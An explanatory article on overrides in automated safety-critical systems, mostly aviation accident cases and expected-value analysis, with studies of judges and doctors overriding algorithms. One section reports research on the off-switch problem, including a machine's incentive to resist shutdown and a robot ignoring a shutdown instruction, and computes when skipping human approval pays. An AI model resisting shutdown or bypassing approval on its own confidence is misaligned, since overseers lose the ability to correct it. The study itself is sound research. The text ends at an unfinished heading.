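# Override mechanisms in safety-critical systems and how operators learn when to use them

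## What an override is and what it asks of the operator

An override is an action a person takes to stop, oppose or bypass what an automated system is doing or preventing. A driver overrides cruise control by pressing the brake. Pilots, nurses and the people who run nuclear and chemical plants depend on automatic equipment that can injure or kill when it goes wrong, and an override is often their only way to correct the problem in time. It does little good unless the person at the controls, whom engineers call the operator, knows when to use it, and many operators have to decide without ever having needed one before.

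The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US regulator's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, defines an override more narrowly, as an action that opposes the autopilot "without first disengaging" it. By that definition, a pilot who pulls on the control column while the autopilot is flying has overridden it, but one who presses the disconnect button has not. The wider sense covers both, since both pilots have decided that the machine is wrong. The difference matters because if the autopilot stays engaged when the pilot takes the controls, the two may work against each other. Such a conflict contributed to an accident at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, according to EASA (2006), the European regulator.

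Several related terms are easy to confuse with an override. An interlock is a device that blocks an action until specified safety conditions hold. For example, a microwave oven will not heat while its door is open. A bypass is an override that temporarily disables an interlock or other protective function, often so that technicians can do maintenance or start up a plant. Bypasses cause trouble when someone forgets to remove them. A working paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes an airliner approaching a runway whose glideslope transmitter (the source of the radio beam that guides aircraft down) had a fault. Someone had left the equipment in a mode that bypassed its monitor. The cockpit instruments showed the aircraft exactly on the beam wherever it went, and it descended towards a point 5.5 miles short of the runway without any warning.

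An emergency stop, such as the red button beside an escalator, halts the whole machine, so it suits equipment that is safe when still. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) distinguishes processes that can shut down from those that must be kept stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Most difficult overrides involve the second kind, because the operator has to take over a process that is still running. Turning up a thermostat or dialling a new heading into an autopilot is not an override, because it gives the machine a new target and leaves it running.

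### Authority in both directions

A machine may also block or correct a person's actions. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, rank the ways technology can intrude on someone's work, with "takeovers" and "hard stops" at the top. In a takeover, the machine acts without the user's input, as when a car brakes by itself before a collision. In a hard stop, it blocks further work until the user has met some condition, as an interlock does. Designers also build in limits, only some of which an operator can push through with effort.

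People disagree about how much authority a machine should have. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo argue that people must always be able to take full control because they are responsible for the outcome. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. ALPA Japan's *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, a pilots' position paper, recommends that pilots alone choose the level of automation in normal operation. A 2003 FAA design standard is slightly more permissive, and would let automation veto a person's action only when the person has too little time to decide. These are recommendations, and Jalaeian and colleagues say theirs still need to be tested in practice.

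### Four steps, and one approach to Sydney

To override a machine successfully, an operator must notice that something is wrong, judge that the machine is the cause, work the right control, and then run the system without the machine. On 10 September 2025, the crew of a Boeing 767 freighter had to do all four on the way into Sydney. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, describes the flight in its final report, *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU near Sydney Airport* (2026).

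A Boeing 767's autopilot was about to follow the glideslope down when two Airbus A380s taxied in front of the antenna and disturbed the beam. The 767 pitched nose-down and began to sink below the proper path. No alert appeared for the first 15 seconds, because Boeing had designed the autopilot to hold a steady attitude through brief interference and alert the crew only if the condition lasts. The first officer, who was flying, saw the caution message when it appeared and also saw that the descent had steepened. A relief pilot in the seat behind called out that they were too low. The captain was responsible for monitoring the flight path, but nobody reported hearing the captain call out a deviation.

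The first officer also recognised that the autopilot had stopped following the glideslope. None of the three knew why. They believed air traffic control was keeping other aircraft clear of the antenna, and they remembered a Boeing bulletin describing this behaviour only after landing. But an operator can override a machine without fully diagnosing the problem. Under the airline's manual, crews were to disengage any automatic flight system if it was not operating as expected or if there was any doubt.

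After seeing that the autopilot was wrong, the crew left it engaged for another 67 seconds, descending at about 1,650 feet a minute. They thought they had height and time to spare, and used the time to discuss changing to a type of approach that doesn't use the glideslope. Another page of the same manual allowed that change under certain conditions, and the ATSB called it understandable that they considered it. The FAA's guidance to manufacturers calls for a much faster response from test pilots demonstrating an autopilot malfunction, who are to begin the recovery one second after the point of recognition on approach and three seconds after it in cruise. The comparison is loose, because the guidance is newer than the 767 and the autopilot at Sydney was behaving as Boeing had designed it to on a bad signal, but the difference is still large. The eCFR, the published code of US federal regulations,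 specifies only that the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time".

Working the control is usually the easy part of an override. US rules require an autopilot disconnect button on each control wheel, and under FAA guidance pilots should be able to find it without looking and press it without shifting their grip. Some other controls are easier to get wrong. According to the same guidance, pilots who moved from one aircraft type to another have confused the button that disengages the automatic throttle with the one that commands a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away.

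At 1,850 feet the first officer disconnected the autopilot and raised the nose. The 767 levelled at 1,700 feet, roughly 1,000 feet below the glideslope. The crew now had to fly it themselves, and for some seconds they did not do so decisively. After about ten seconds of level flight the aircraft began to sink again, and it lost another 150 feet before they started a go-around, 26 seconds after the disconnection. Boeing's procedure for glideslope interference called for a go-around as soon as the alerts appeared. The crew landed normally on the second approach.

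A crew can do better even with less help from warnings. Learmount, writing in the aviation magazine *Flight International*, describes an Air New Zealand 767 that approached Apia, Samoa, in 2000 following a false signal that set off no warning. The pilots grew suspicious because their distance from the airport did not match their altitude, and they abandoned the approach.

### Missed and needless overrides

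At Sydney the machine was wrong and the operator did not override it in time. This was a missed override, though it caused no harm. The opposite error is a needless override, in which the operator overrides a machine that is right. Any change that makes an override easier to use will tend to reduce missed overrides and increase needless ones.

On some aircraft, the autopilot disconnects when a pilot applies about 25 pounds of force to the control column. The FAA wants the threshold low enough for a pilot to overpower the autopilot deliberately, but high enough that someone who bumps the column while climbing into the seat does not disconnect it. For approach and landing, it has accepted higher thresholds on some aircraft types to reduce nuisance disconnections.

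When a machine is rarely wrong, even an accurate operator can make far more needless overrides than correct ones. In an invented example, a machine is wrong once in 1,000 uses, and its operator judges it correctly 99 times in 100, whether it is right or wrong. Over 100,000 uses, the machine is wrong 100 times and the operator catches 99 of those errors. But the operator also overrides the machine 999 times when it was right, which is about ten needless overrides for every correct one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A needless go-around uses fuel and takes a few minutes, while failing to make a necessary one can cause a crash. If the machine was about to prevent a collision, however, a needless override can be deadly.

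### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge gives the best-known explanation of why trained operators miss the moment to override. Designers who think people are unreliable try to take them out of the system, but leave them the tasks that the designers can't automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, chiefly watching the automatic equipment and taking over when it fails. The operator therefore has to handle the rare, hard cases without the routine work that used to provide practice for them.

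Bainbridge described several kinds of skill that operators lose when they monitor a process instead of running it by hand, starting with manual control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in few actions, while a beginner overshoots and sends the output swinging around the target. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may take over with a beginner's skill, when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

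Monitoring does not keep a person ready either. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Perhaps the final irony, Bainbridge wrote, is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

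Much of this argument rests on scattered studies, and the last point is hedged with "may". Later writers have found organisations doing the reverse of what Bainbridge recommends. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, observe that automation removes simple physical tasks and leaves mental ones that look easy, so organisations put less emphasis on training. They cite a US Coast Guard examination for radar operators in which 75% of the questions tested skills that newer equipment had automated. The Sydney approach fits Bainbridge's account only in part. The first officer noticed the problem within seconds of the alert and could fly the aircraft by hand, so practice at deciding might have shortened those 67 seconds, but it is not obvious that practice at monitoring or handling would have.

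### Use, misuse and disuse

Most of the field now uses the vocabulary from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people work with automation. "Use" means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off, so a well-judged override counts as use. "Misuse" is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. "Disuse" is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. "Abuse" is the automation of a task by designers and managers without due regard for its effects on the people involved, which is close to Bainbridge's complaint.

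Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automatic controllers and lost whatever benefit they offered. Misuse tends to produce missed overrides and disuse needless ones, but misuse and disuse describe how a person relies on a machine, whereas a missed or needless override is a single event. A careful operator can miss an override because the equipment gave no sign of trouble.

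False alarms are a common cause of disuse. According to Parasuraman and Riley, they arise because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the dangerous condition occurs. Most of the alarms are then false, and people stop heeding them.

### Who is involved

An override depends on several parties besides the operator. The designer builds the system and its override. A regulator approves the design and sets rules for its use. The operating organisation, such as an airline or a hospital, runs the system and employs the operator. The trainer teaches the operator, and may belong to the designer, the operating organisation or a separate company. The designer is usually the first to know how the system can go wrong, but somebody else decides what the operator hears about it. Information about the conditions of use, meaning the circumstances that call for the override,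 can be lost each time one party passes it to another.

All of these parties contributed to what the Sydney crew knew. Boeing had issued its bulletin on glideslope interference in November 2021, and the airline said its training covered it. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority had published advice that pilots practising automatic landings, as this crew was, should not expect controllers to protect the signal. The airline's manual gave the weather limits above which the protection lapsed, but the training materials the ATSB reviewed left them out. The manual also included an instruction to notify air traffic control of an automatic landing, which implied that doing so would secure the protection. Two of the three pilots believed it had. The ATSB thought this mistake probably did not affect how the crew responded once the aircraft began to sink.

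## When letting the operator override makes a system safer

A designer deciding whether to allow an override has to weigh the machine errors it would correct against the needless overrides it would bring. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) addresses a similar choice, whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures, by comparing their expected values, meaning average results over many occasions. For each candidate, the designer estimates the chances of missing a real failure and of raising a false alarm, then combines these with the prior probability of a failure and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. The designer picks the candidate with the better expected value.

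With an override, the machine still performs the task, and the designer has to decide whether a person may also intervene. The same method gives a simple test for this decision. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong on a given occasion, h the chance that the operator overrides it when it is wrong, and f the chance that the operator overrides it when it is right. Let C be the loss from an uncorrected machine error and D the loss from a needless override.

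Without an override, the expected loss is p·C. With one, the operator still misses some of the machine's errors, which costs p·(1−h)·C, and needless overrides add (1−p)·f·D. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the override helps only if:

p·h·C > (1−p)·f·D

The left side is the loss that overrides prevent, and the right side is the loss they cause. In an invented example, the machine is wrong once in 1,000 occasions (p = 0.001), an uncorrected error causes a loss of 100 units (C), a needless override causes a loss of 10 (D), and the operator catches 80% of the errors (h = 0.8).

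| Arrangement | Loss from machine errors | Loss from needless overrides | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Override, f = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Override, f = 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Override, f = 0.005, but only half of warranted overrides succeed | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The break-even point for this system is about one needless override in 125 occasions, so an operator who needlessly overrides the machine once in 100 makes the system worse, while one who does so once in 200 makes it better. In the last row, half of the warranted overrides fail, for instance because the operator uses the control too late, and the whole benefit disappears.

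Under this test, needless overrides matter more as the machine becomes more reliable. In the example, the operator has to be about 100 times as likely to override when the machine is wrong as when it is right. If engineers cut the machine's error rate to one in 10,000, that ratio rises to about 1,000, because overrides can now prevent only a tenth as much loss while the operator has almost exactly as many chances to override needlessly. If nothing else changes, an override that was worth having on the old machine may be harmful on the new one. A designer can respond with obstacles that lower f or training that raises h.

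Nobody knows p for a new machine. Suppose the designer believes it is one in 10,000 and leaves the override out, with f at 0.005. If the designer is right, leaving it out lowers the average loss by about 0.04 units per occasion. If the machine is actually wrong once in 100, leaving it out raises the average loss by about 0.75 units. So a designer who is unsure of the machine's reliability has a reason to include an override even when the best estimate of p alone would not justify one.

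### When the answer changes in seconds

The losses can also change while the operator is deciding. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a mathematical model of an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should abandon the take-off below a speed called V1 and continue above it, because too little runway may then remain to stop. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to brake. In the model, the engine sensor can give a false alert, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and the loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances.

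Inagaki calculated the expected loss given that an alert had sounded, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say. The pilot should decide well below V1, but the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the alert is genuine. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

These results depend on the model's assumptions, including what the cockpit display shows the pilot. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it with little time to decide. Inagaki showed that a pilot could keep authority throughout if the display gave a direct "Go" or "Abort" message. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

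### Hard and soft limits

Airliner manufacturers differ on whether pilots can override the flight computers' limits. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces, so the computers can block or resist a dangerous command. Airbus uses hard limits in "normal law", the standard mode of its flight computers. The aircraft will not exceed 2.5 g, or two and a half times the force of gravity, however far back the pilot pulls the sidestick. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. If the pilot rolls the aircraft past a preset bank angle, the control wheel becomes much heavier, but the pilot can keep rolling by applying more force.

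Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) supports the company's approach by reporting that accidents from loss of control in flight are down 89% on the latest generation of aircraft with such protection. This figure can't settle the argument between hard and soft limits, because Airbus lists the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the protected types. The newest aircraft also differ from older ones in many ways besides flight envelope protection.

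A better argument for hard limits is that they let a pilot react quickly without having to judge how hard to maneuver. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the sidestick all the way back, and the computers will hold the aircraft near its safe limits. Without that protection, the pilot has to pull hard enough to clear the mountain but gently enough to avoid a stall, which few people could judge well while frightened. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

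The case for soft limits also starts with an aircraft heading toward a mountain. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Bubble of Protection* (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association. Rogers conceded that a pull above 3.8 g might damage the aircraft, but said that its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". Pilots who shared this view pointed to a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled far more than 2.5 g to get out of the dive, and landed safely in San Francisco. The pull was worth making, though limits on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

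A hard limit prevents both needless and warranted overrides through the normal controls. A soft limit allows both and relies on the extra effort of overriding to discourage needless ones. The choice should therefore depend on how often the machine imposes its limit wrongly and whether pilots can tell when it does. Two flights, 42 years apart, show how badly the assumptions behind each kind of limit can fail.

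### Staines, 1972: the machine was right

On 18 June 1972 a British European Airways (BEA) Trident took off from London Heathrow for Brussels and crashed near Staines two and a half minutes after the crew released the brakes. All 118 people on board died. The official account is the AAIB's *Report of the Public Inquiry* (1973).

The Trident's wings had movable front edges called droops, which the crew extended so that the aircraft could fly slowly without stalling. A stick-shaker warned the pilots of an approaching stall by vibrating the control columns. If they did not respond, the stick-pusher, a ram driven by compressed air, pushed the columns forward to lower the nose. Hawker Siddeley, the manufacturer, also fitted a lever that let the crew disable the stick-pusher if it malfunctioned.

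Somebody in the cockpit retracted the droops 114 seconds after brake release. The aircraft was flying at 162 knots, about 60 knots too slow to retract them safely, and was immediately close to a stall. The inquiry thought the captain, who had severe heart disease and was probably in pain, had most likely mistaken the droop lever for the flap lever. It could not be sure because the aircraft had no cockpit voice recorder.

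The stick-pusher operated at 116 seconds, lowering the nose and disconnecting the autopilot. The nose came up each time the pusher released the columns, and the pusher operated again at 124 and 127 seconds. At 128 seconds one of the crew pulled the lever that disabled it. The Trident pitched up, entered a deep stall from which it could not recover at that height, and hit the ground 22 seconds later.

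The stick-pusher had operated correctly all three times. The crew could have saved the aircraft by extending the droops again before disabling the stick-pusher, or by holding the control column forward after a push. But they did not know that the droops had retracted. They were in cloud, their speed looked safe for the configuration they thought they had, and the aircraft's attitude seemed normal. Their training had led them to expect a steady progression from stick-shaker to stick-pusher, but after the droops retracted the two came about half a second apart. The crew could see no reason for the stick-pusher to be pushing them towards the ground. The inquiry concluded that, given what they knew, "the decision to dump was inevitable."

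Pilots had little reason to distrust the stick-pusher, which had not once operated falsely in flight in the six and a half years before the accident. The stick-shaker had a worse reputation, partly because a signal from one of the two sensing probes could set it off, while the stick-pusher needed both. The inquiry doubted that anyone had drawn pilots' attention to this difference clearly enough. If no one had, a crew could easily have extended their distrust of the stick-shaker to the more reliable stick-pusher.

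The evidence conflicts on how often Trident pilots would have disabled a working stick-pusher. Before the accident, a Trident captain named Childs regularly asked co-pilots what they would do if the stall warning operated. More than half said they would pull the override lever as soon as they felt the stick-shaker. Childs raised his concern with four managers and a government inspector, without result. After the accident, BEA questioned 21 captains who had seen co-pilots face real stall warnings, and all 21 were satisfied with how the co-pilots had responded. The inquiry could not reconcile the two findings. Childs's co-pilots may have thought he was asking about a malfunction, or the accident may have influenced the captains' answers.

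An earlier flight suggests that the average matters less than the situation. In May 1970 a Trident leaving Heathrow for Naples had the same kind of emergency, after one of its crew apparently retracted the equivalent devices by mistake. The second pilot was already turning to pull the override lever when a gauge showed what had happened. Both crews took a correct stick-push for a false one. A pilot who would obey the stick-pusher in an ordinary stall might disable it when the reason for the push was hidden, and a single figure for f doesn't show that difference.

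BEA had a chance to learn from the 1970 flight. The crew did not report how close they had come to disabling the system, and investigators concentrated on finding a mechanical fault. In August 1970 the airline's general manager of flight operations asked for changes to training or procedures to prevent a repeat, but the operational side did nothing. After the crash, the inquiry recommended a lock to stop crews retracting the droops at too low a speed, and training on this kind of stall. None of its ten recommendations and suggestions was to remove the override lever.

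### Lufthansa 1829, 2014: the machine was wrong

The opposite happened to a Lufthansa Airbus A321 on 5 November 2014 as it climbed out of Bilbao, Spain, with 109 people on board, according to an interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015).

An A321 has three vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, known as the angle of attack. If the measured angle passes a threshold, the flight computers lower the nose to prevent a stall. As this aircraft climbed through about 19,500 feet, two of the three vanes froze in position, at readings of about 4.5 degrees. This did no harm at first, but the threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound. By the time the aircraft neared 31,000 feet, the threshold had dropped to 4.2 degrees, so the computers wrongly registered the aircraft as too close to a stall.

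When the speed display looked odd, the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. This was a reasonable override, but it set off the protection, because with the autopilot off the reading no longer had to exceed the threshold by a full degree. The nose dropped at once. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft kept descending, reaching about 4,000 feet a minute.

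About 45 seconds after the disconnection, the captain took over and pulled the sidestick all the way back, which stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet. To stay level, the captain then had to keep the sidestick more than halfway back. Meanwhile, the computers compared the three vanes and rejected the only one that still worked, because its reading differed from the other two.

The crew found no procedure in their emergency handbook that fitted. They reset two of the flight computers, which changed nothing, and exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who suspected from the readings that two vanes had frozen. At 8:59, about 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew followed the technicians' suggestion and switched off one of the units that pass the vane readings to the flight computers. The computers had already rejected another unit, so they switched to a mode without the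 stall protection. The captain could stop pulling, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

The crew were lucky that a full pull was enough. A month later Airbus warned operators that if two or three vanes stuck at the same angle, even holding the sidestick fully back might not stop the nose from going down. It told crews to switch off two of the three data units in that situation, and European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day. The procedure gave pilots an official, though indirect, way to override the aircraft's hard limit.

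Airbus later modified aircraft to address the underlying problem. EASA (2019) confirmed that the emergency procedure was still beneficial on unmodified aircraft, but required operators of modified ones to remove it from their manuals. This fits the expected-value test. The procedure is less useful when the fault is less likely, but a crew who used it needlessly would still lose their stall protection.

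Neither flight proves one manufacturer's philosophy right. The Lufthansa crew had 27,000 feet of altitude and nearly an hour to find the right switch. The Trident crew had 34 seconds between the first stick-push and impact, so even if the stick-pusher had been faulty, an override that took an hour to find would not have helped them. A quick override is most valuable close to the ground, where a needless one is also most dangerous. Both crews lacked a way to see why the system was intervening. A display that showed at a glance that the droops were retracted or that the vanes gave conflicting readings would have helped under either kind of limit.

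### The off-switch game

Artificial intelligence researchers have also studied when a machine would have reason to accept an override. A machine built to pursue a fixed goal may have an incentive to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell looked for conditions under which this incentive goes away.

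In their model a robot is considering an action that has some value U to a person. U may be positive or negative. The person knows what it is, but the robot has only a range of possibilities with a probability for each. The robot has three options:

- It can act immediately, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

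If the person always decides correctly, they allow the action only when U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is at least as much as the better of acting immediately and switching off, and it is more whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. So a robot designed to do what the person wants, but uncertain what that is, gains by leaving the off switch alone. It gains nothing by waiting if it is already certain about U.

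Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that its action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. Waiting for approval from a person who always judges correctly is worth 8 on average, because that person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Human error weakens the result. If the person stops 80% of harmful actions and mistakenly stops 10% of good ones, waiting is worth 6.4, which is still better than acting. If the person instead mistakenly stops half of the good ones, waiting is worth only 3.2, and acting is better. When U has only two possible values, this comparison is the same as the test at the start of this section, where p is the chance that the action is harmful, C is the harm, and D is the benefit lost when the person blocks a good action.

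Confidence has the same effect. If the robot estimates only a 2% chance of harm, waiting for the person who intervenes needlessly 10% of the time is worth about 8.7, against 9.4 for acting immediately. If that estimate is right, ignoring the person is the better policy on average. But the robot relies on its own estimate of p, which may be badly wrong. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gave examples in which a robot with mistaken assumptions about human preferences ignores an instruction to shut down. The overconfident designer poses the same problem, but here the machine itself controls whether the override works, which is a good reason to build an off switch that does not depend on the machine's cooperation.

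### Do people's overrides improve outcomes?

This arithmetic needs values for h and f, which nobody has measured in most fields. Some of the best evidence comes from courts, where an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial and a judge is free to disagree. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines such decisions in one US city, using records that begin in October 2016.

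Outcomes are visible for only some defendants. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime. Comparing the people judges released with the people the algorithm would have released is therefore misleading. The researchers developed methods for estimating the missing outcomes, using the fact that cases are assigned to judges largely by chance.

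They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They also found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

That is a poor result for discretion overall, but it does not mean a court should abolish overrides, which would also discard the good decisions of the 10% of judges whose overrides helped. A court that tracked each judge's results could in principle give those judges more freedom, although judges might reasonably object to being ranked by a statistical estimate. The 90% figure should not be applied to pilots, because judges can take their time considering advice, while pilots override a machine in seconds and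 often see the consequences immediately.

Putting pressure on people to follow the algorithm may not help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This is a little surprising given the earlier finding, since replacing bad overrides with the algorithm's choices should have improved outcomes. Perhaps the overrides that judges gave up under public scrutiny were not their worst ones.

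Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than most of the bail judges. They use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. The workers also had the details of the call, which gave them some independent way to notice when a score made no sense.

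*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 clinical experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered suggestions. They were free to reject the bad advice and had been taught to evaluate it critically, but they often failed to override it.

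The experiment was small and used written cases instead of patients. It also gave one group wrong AI suggestions half the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. A doctor who meets an error once in 1,000 cases may be even less ready for it. Because both groups received AI suggestions, the trial measured the harm from bad advice but could not show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

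## What an override switches off and what it leaves working

The scope of an override is everything it disables. An override that stops a machine's error may also disable something the operator needs in order to recover. The Lufthansa crew, for example, had to give up their stall protection to stop the A321 from pushing its nose down. The scope can also be too narrow, so that part of the machine keeps counteracting the operator's actions.

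| Kind of override | What it disables | What still works | Can the machine resume by itself? | What the operator must do by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing against the machine, such as holding the control column against an engaged autopilot | Nothing, or only the part the operator is pushing on | The rest of the automatic system | Yes, as soon as the operator lets go | Keep up the force |
| A momentary opposing command, such as pressing a trim switch | The machine's command, while the operator holds the switch | The automatic function and its power supply | Yes, sometimes within seconds | Correct the machine again each time it acts |
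| Disconnecting the function, such as pressing the autopilot disconnect button | That one function | Powered controls and other automatic functions | Usually not, until someone re-engages it | Do the function's work, starting from wherever it left the controls |
| Cutting the power to a motor | Everything that uses the motor, including the operator's own switches | A mechanical backup, if there is one | Not until someone restores the power | Move by muscle what the motor used to move |
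| An emergency stop | The whole machine, or nearly all of it | Brakes and other safety devices, on a well-designed machine | It should not, without a deliberate restart | Find the fault, then restart |

These overrides do not reverse what the machine has already done. If an autopilot has spent half a minute moving the tail to the wrong angle, the tail stays at that angle when the pilot disconnects the autopilot. The operator then has to correct the error with whatever controls the override has left working.

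If a machine is safe when still, its emergency stop can disable working functions along with the faulty one, because nobody has to control the machine once it has stopped. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet is an exception. It will drop its load if the magnet loses power, so its designer has to keep the magnet on while stopping everything else.

Designers give airline pilots separate ways to shut down separate functions, and expect them to do the job of whatever they shut down by some other means. If one button shut down the engines, the flight computers and the motors that move the controls, the pilots would lose most of their means of steering while the aircraft was still travelling at hundreds of feet a second. Stopping a single part can also be dangerous. A movable tail surface does no harm if it stops near the correct angle, but the pilots may be unable to hold the aircraft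 level if it stops far from that angle.

### What the US rule accepts

The US rule 14 CFR 25.672 covers automatic systems that an airliner needs to meet handling requirements. Pilots must be able to begin countering a failure of such a system without exceptional skill or strength. They may do this either by "deactivation of the system, or a failed portion thereof" or by "movement of the flight controls in the normal sense", such as pulling back on the column to raise the nose. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, quotes both options in a footnote.

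So a designer may rely on the pilot pushing against the machine as the first response to a failure. But that part of the rule covers only the "initial counteraction", and a pilot who can hold the nose up at first may not be able to do so if the machine keeps acting. Another part, which Boeing reproduced in its safety analysis of the 737 MAX's tail controls, requires that after any single failure the aircraft remain safely controllable and its trim stay good enough for it to continue flying and land. The rule permits a designer to let pilots switch off only the failed portion of a system, but does not require it.

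### How the 737 trims itself

Two surfaces on the tail of a 737 raise and lower the nose. The elevators, along the rear edge, follow the pilot's control column. The horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface in front of them, swivels more slowly. Pilots trim the aircraft by setting the stabiliser at an angle where the aircraft flies steadily without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. They usually have to re-trim when the speed changes. Until someone does, the pilot has to hold the column against a steady force, and if the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators cannot compensate.

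An electric motor moves the stabiliser. The pilots run the motor with thumb switches on their control wheels, and the autopilot and flight computers can run it too. As a backup, the pilots can turn a trim wheel in the cockpit, which moves the stabiliser through cables. The trim wheel has priority over the thumb switches, which have priority over automatic trim, according to former Boeing flight-controls engineer Peter Lemme's blog, Satcom Guru.

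On the MAX, Boeing added another automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those on the previous model, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. In some unusual conditions, such as close to a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow (FAA, 2020). MCAS corrected this by moving the stabiliser nose-down, so that a pilot pulling the nose up had to pull harder.

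The original version worked as follows:

1. A flight computer read the angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.
2. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and the reading passed a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. It could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and by less at high speed.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
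4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their thumb switches.
5. If the reading was still high five seconds after a pilot released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so its largest movement took a little over nine seconds. With a working sensor, MCAS would normally make this movement once and reverse it when the pilot lowered the nose. But if a failed sensor gave a constant high reading, lowering the nose did not change the reading, so MCAS never moved the stabiliser back.

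The FAA found that releasing a thumb switch reset MCAS, however briefly the pilot had pressed it. A pilot who corrected the trim therefore also started the five-second wait before the next nose-down movement. Each movement began from the stabiliser's current position, so small shortfalls in the pilot's corrections added up. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moves it back only 2 degrees, after five rounds it is 2.5 degrees out of position, as much as one full MCAS movement.

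The crew of Lion Air flight 610, a MAX, countered MCAS in this way after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down twice, and the crew countered it each time. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it worked only with the flaps up. They were apparently unaware that MCAS existed, and it started again when they retracted the flaps. Over the next six minutes it acted more than 20 times, according to the NTSB. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

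### Why pulling the column did not stop it

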